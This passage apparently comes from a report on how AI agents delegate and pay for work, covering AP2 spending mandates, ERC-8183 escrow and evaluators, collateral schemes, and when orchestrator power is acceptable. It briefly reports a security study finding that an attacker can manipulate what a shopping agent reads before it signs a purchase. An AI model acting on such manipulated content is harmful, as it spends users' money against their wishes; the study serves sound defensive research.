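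AP2 uses signed mandates that state what an agent may buy or spend. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) describe how version 0.2, released in April 2026, lets a user set limits and then leave the agent to shop alone. They found no complete public deployment, so they built their own. Their tests showed that a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a purchase matches the user's wishes, because an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before it signs. A spending limit still caps the loss from such an attack.

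AP2 doesn't make payment depend on good work. Its specification leaves the details of the sale to other protocols, though AP2 mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute. In a draft, Stone (2026) proposes adding delivery checks and escrow, in which a third party or program holds the money until the work is done.

### Escrow and the agent that judges the work

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard in the table, requires the client to put the full payment into escrow. The delegatee then submits its work, and an evaluator approves or rejects it. If the job expires, the client can get its money back. Neither side has to trust the other to pay or deliver, but both depend on the evaluator, which alone can mark the job complete.

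In the online discussion of *ERC-8183*, one commenter asked why a satisfied client couldn't itself release the money. Another pointed out that the standard covers only one payment for one submission, and suggested linking two jobs to handle work in phases. Staged payment would need a similar arrangement.

*SoK* (2026), a paper on economic infrastructure for agents, reports tests of the escrow on tasks that a program could check exactly. The basic version allows approval after the deadline if nobody has completed a refund, so the outcome depends on which request arrives first. Two stricter versions require approval before the deadline, and neither paid out in any of its 12 late test cases. The stricter rule is more predictable, but a delegatee could presumably deliver on time and go unpaid because the evaluator was slow.

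The Agent Commerce Protocol, a platform for hiring agents, already uses a similar escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that every job on the platform settles through one shared contract. A fault in that contract could hold up payment for all of them, including jobs between agents that are otherwise independent.

Other proposals add protections to escrow. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) adds collateral and an underwriter for jobs in which an agent handles a client's money. An agent that refuses to put up the collateral can continue the job only if the client accepts the full risk. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's agent. An isolated system holds the payment and the passport, and the agent must attach a proof that each action obeys the contract. The system pays once the trip is booked and the visa granted, or refunds the family at the deadline,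 without needing the family's approval. This would stop the family from withholding payment out of spite, but both sides would depend on the system and on having written the right conditions.

Aviv and colleagues tested security, and the tests in *SoK* checked whether payment followed the rules. Neither measured whether a safeguard leads agents to agree on fairer terms.

### The case for leaving some asymmetry

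Using the best agent for the job means depending on it to some extent. B can do the subtask for 20 and C needs 40, so dividing the work equally between them would waste an average of 10 per job compared with giving it all to B. B may also get better with practice, and splitting the work would slow that down. The assembly line that Li and Dennis use to introduce their idea produces more than separate workers because each agent specialises. But the assembly line was the slowest arrangement in their kitchen, so specialisation can't be assumed to help.

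A single orchestrator also has advantages, because it can see all the tasks and their progress and can move work between agents without negotiating. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that it is a single point of failure, but their market-based alternative risks the endless reassignment described above. They suggest fixed hierarchies for stable conditions and more flexible coordination for uncertain ones. For long chains, they propose deliberately concentrating responsibility in one agent, which accepts full liability for everything its delegatees do. The user then depends heavily on that agent, but knows whom to hold responsible.

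Full redundancy can cost more than the failures it prevents. Suppose B fails in one job out of ten, too late for A to call C. A could have both agents do the subtask from the start, which adds C's cost of 40 to every job. If C never fails, this saves a tenth of the report's value per job on average. Duplication is therefore worthwhile only if the report is worth more than 400, and in the example it is worth 100.

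Checking has a similar drawback. Tomašev and colleagues suggest offering cheap delegation for routine work and stronger assurance for critical work. They worry that poorer users would then have to accept riskier service, and that competing agents would cut expensive checks to lower their prices. They therefore want minimum reliability for everyone, and compulsory checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data. Those rules would make some cheap services unavailable, but an agent that skips checks can harm others when it makes mistakes.

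Asymmetry is easiest to justify when one owner controls all the agents, the work is short and easy to check, and a replacement can take over quickly. Under those conditions, an orchestrator with far more power than its subagents does little harm, and the owner gains nothing by spending resources to improve the prices the agents set among themselves. The owner should still protect against the orchestrator's failure.

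Limits make more sense when agents have different owners, the price is still negotiable after lock-in, or one agent can cause irreversible damage. Narrow permissions and saved work are usually the best first steps because they are cheap and keep the specialist in place. A full duplicate is harder to justify unless a failure would be very expensive. For the firm that sells company reports, a second account with the regulator would probably be worthwhile even if it went unused for months, but a seventh search agent would add almost nothing.

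A market operator should judge these limits differently than a delegator would. A's owner can count a lower price from B as a benefit, but to the operator the lower price is only a transfer from B's side to A's. The operator should require a backup or a portable record only if it prevents enough failures, or protects enough investment, to cover its cost.
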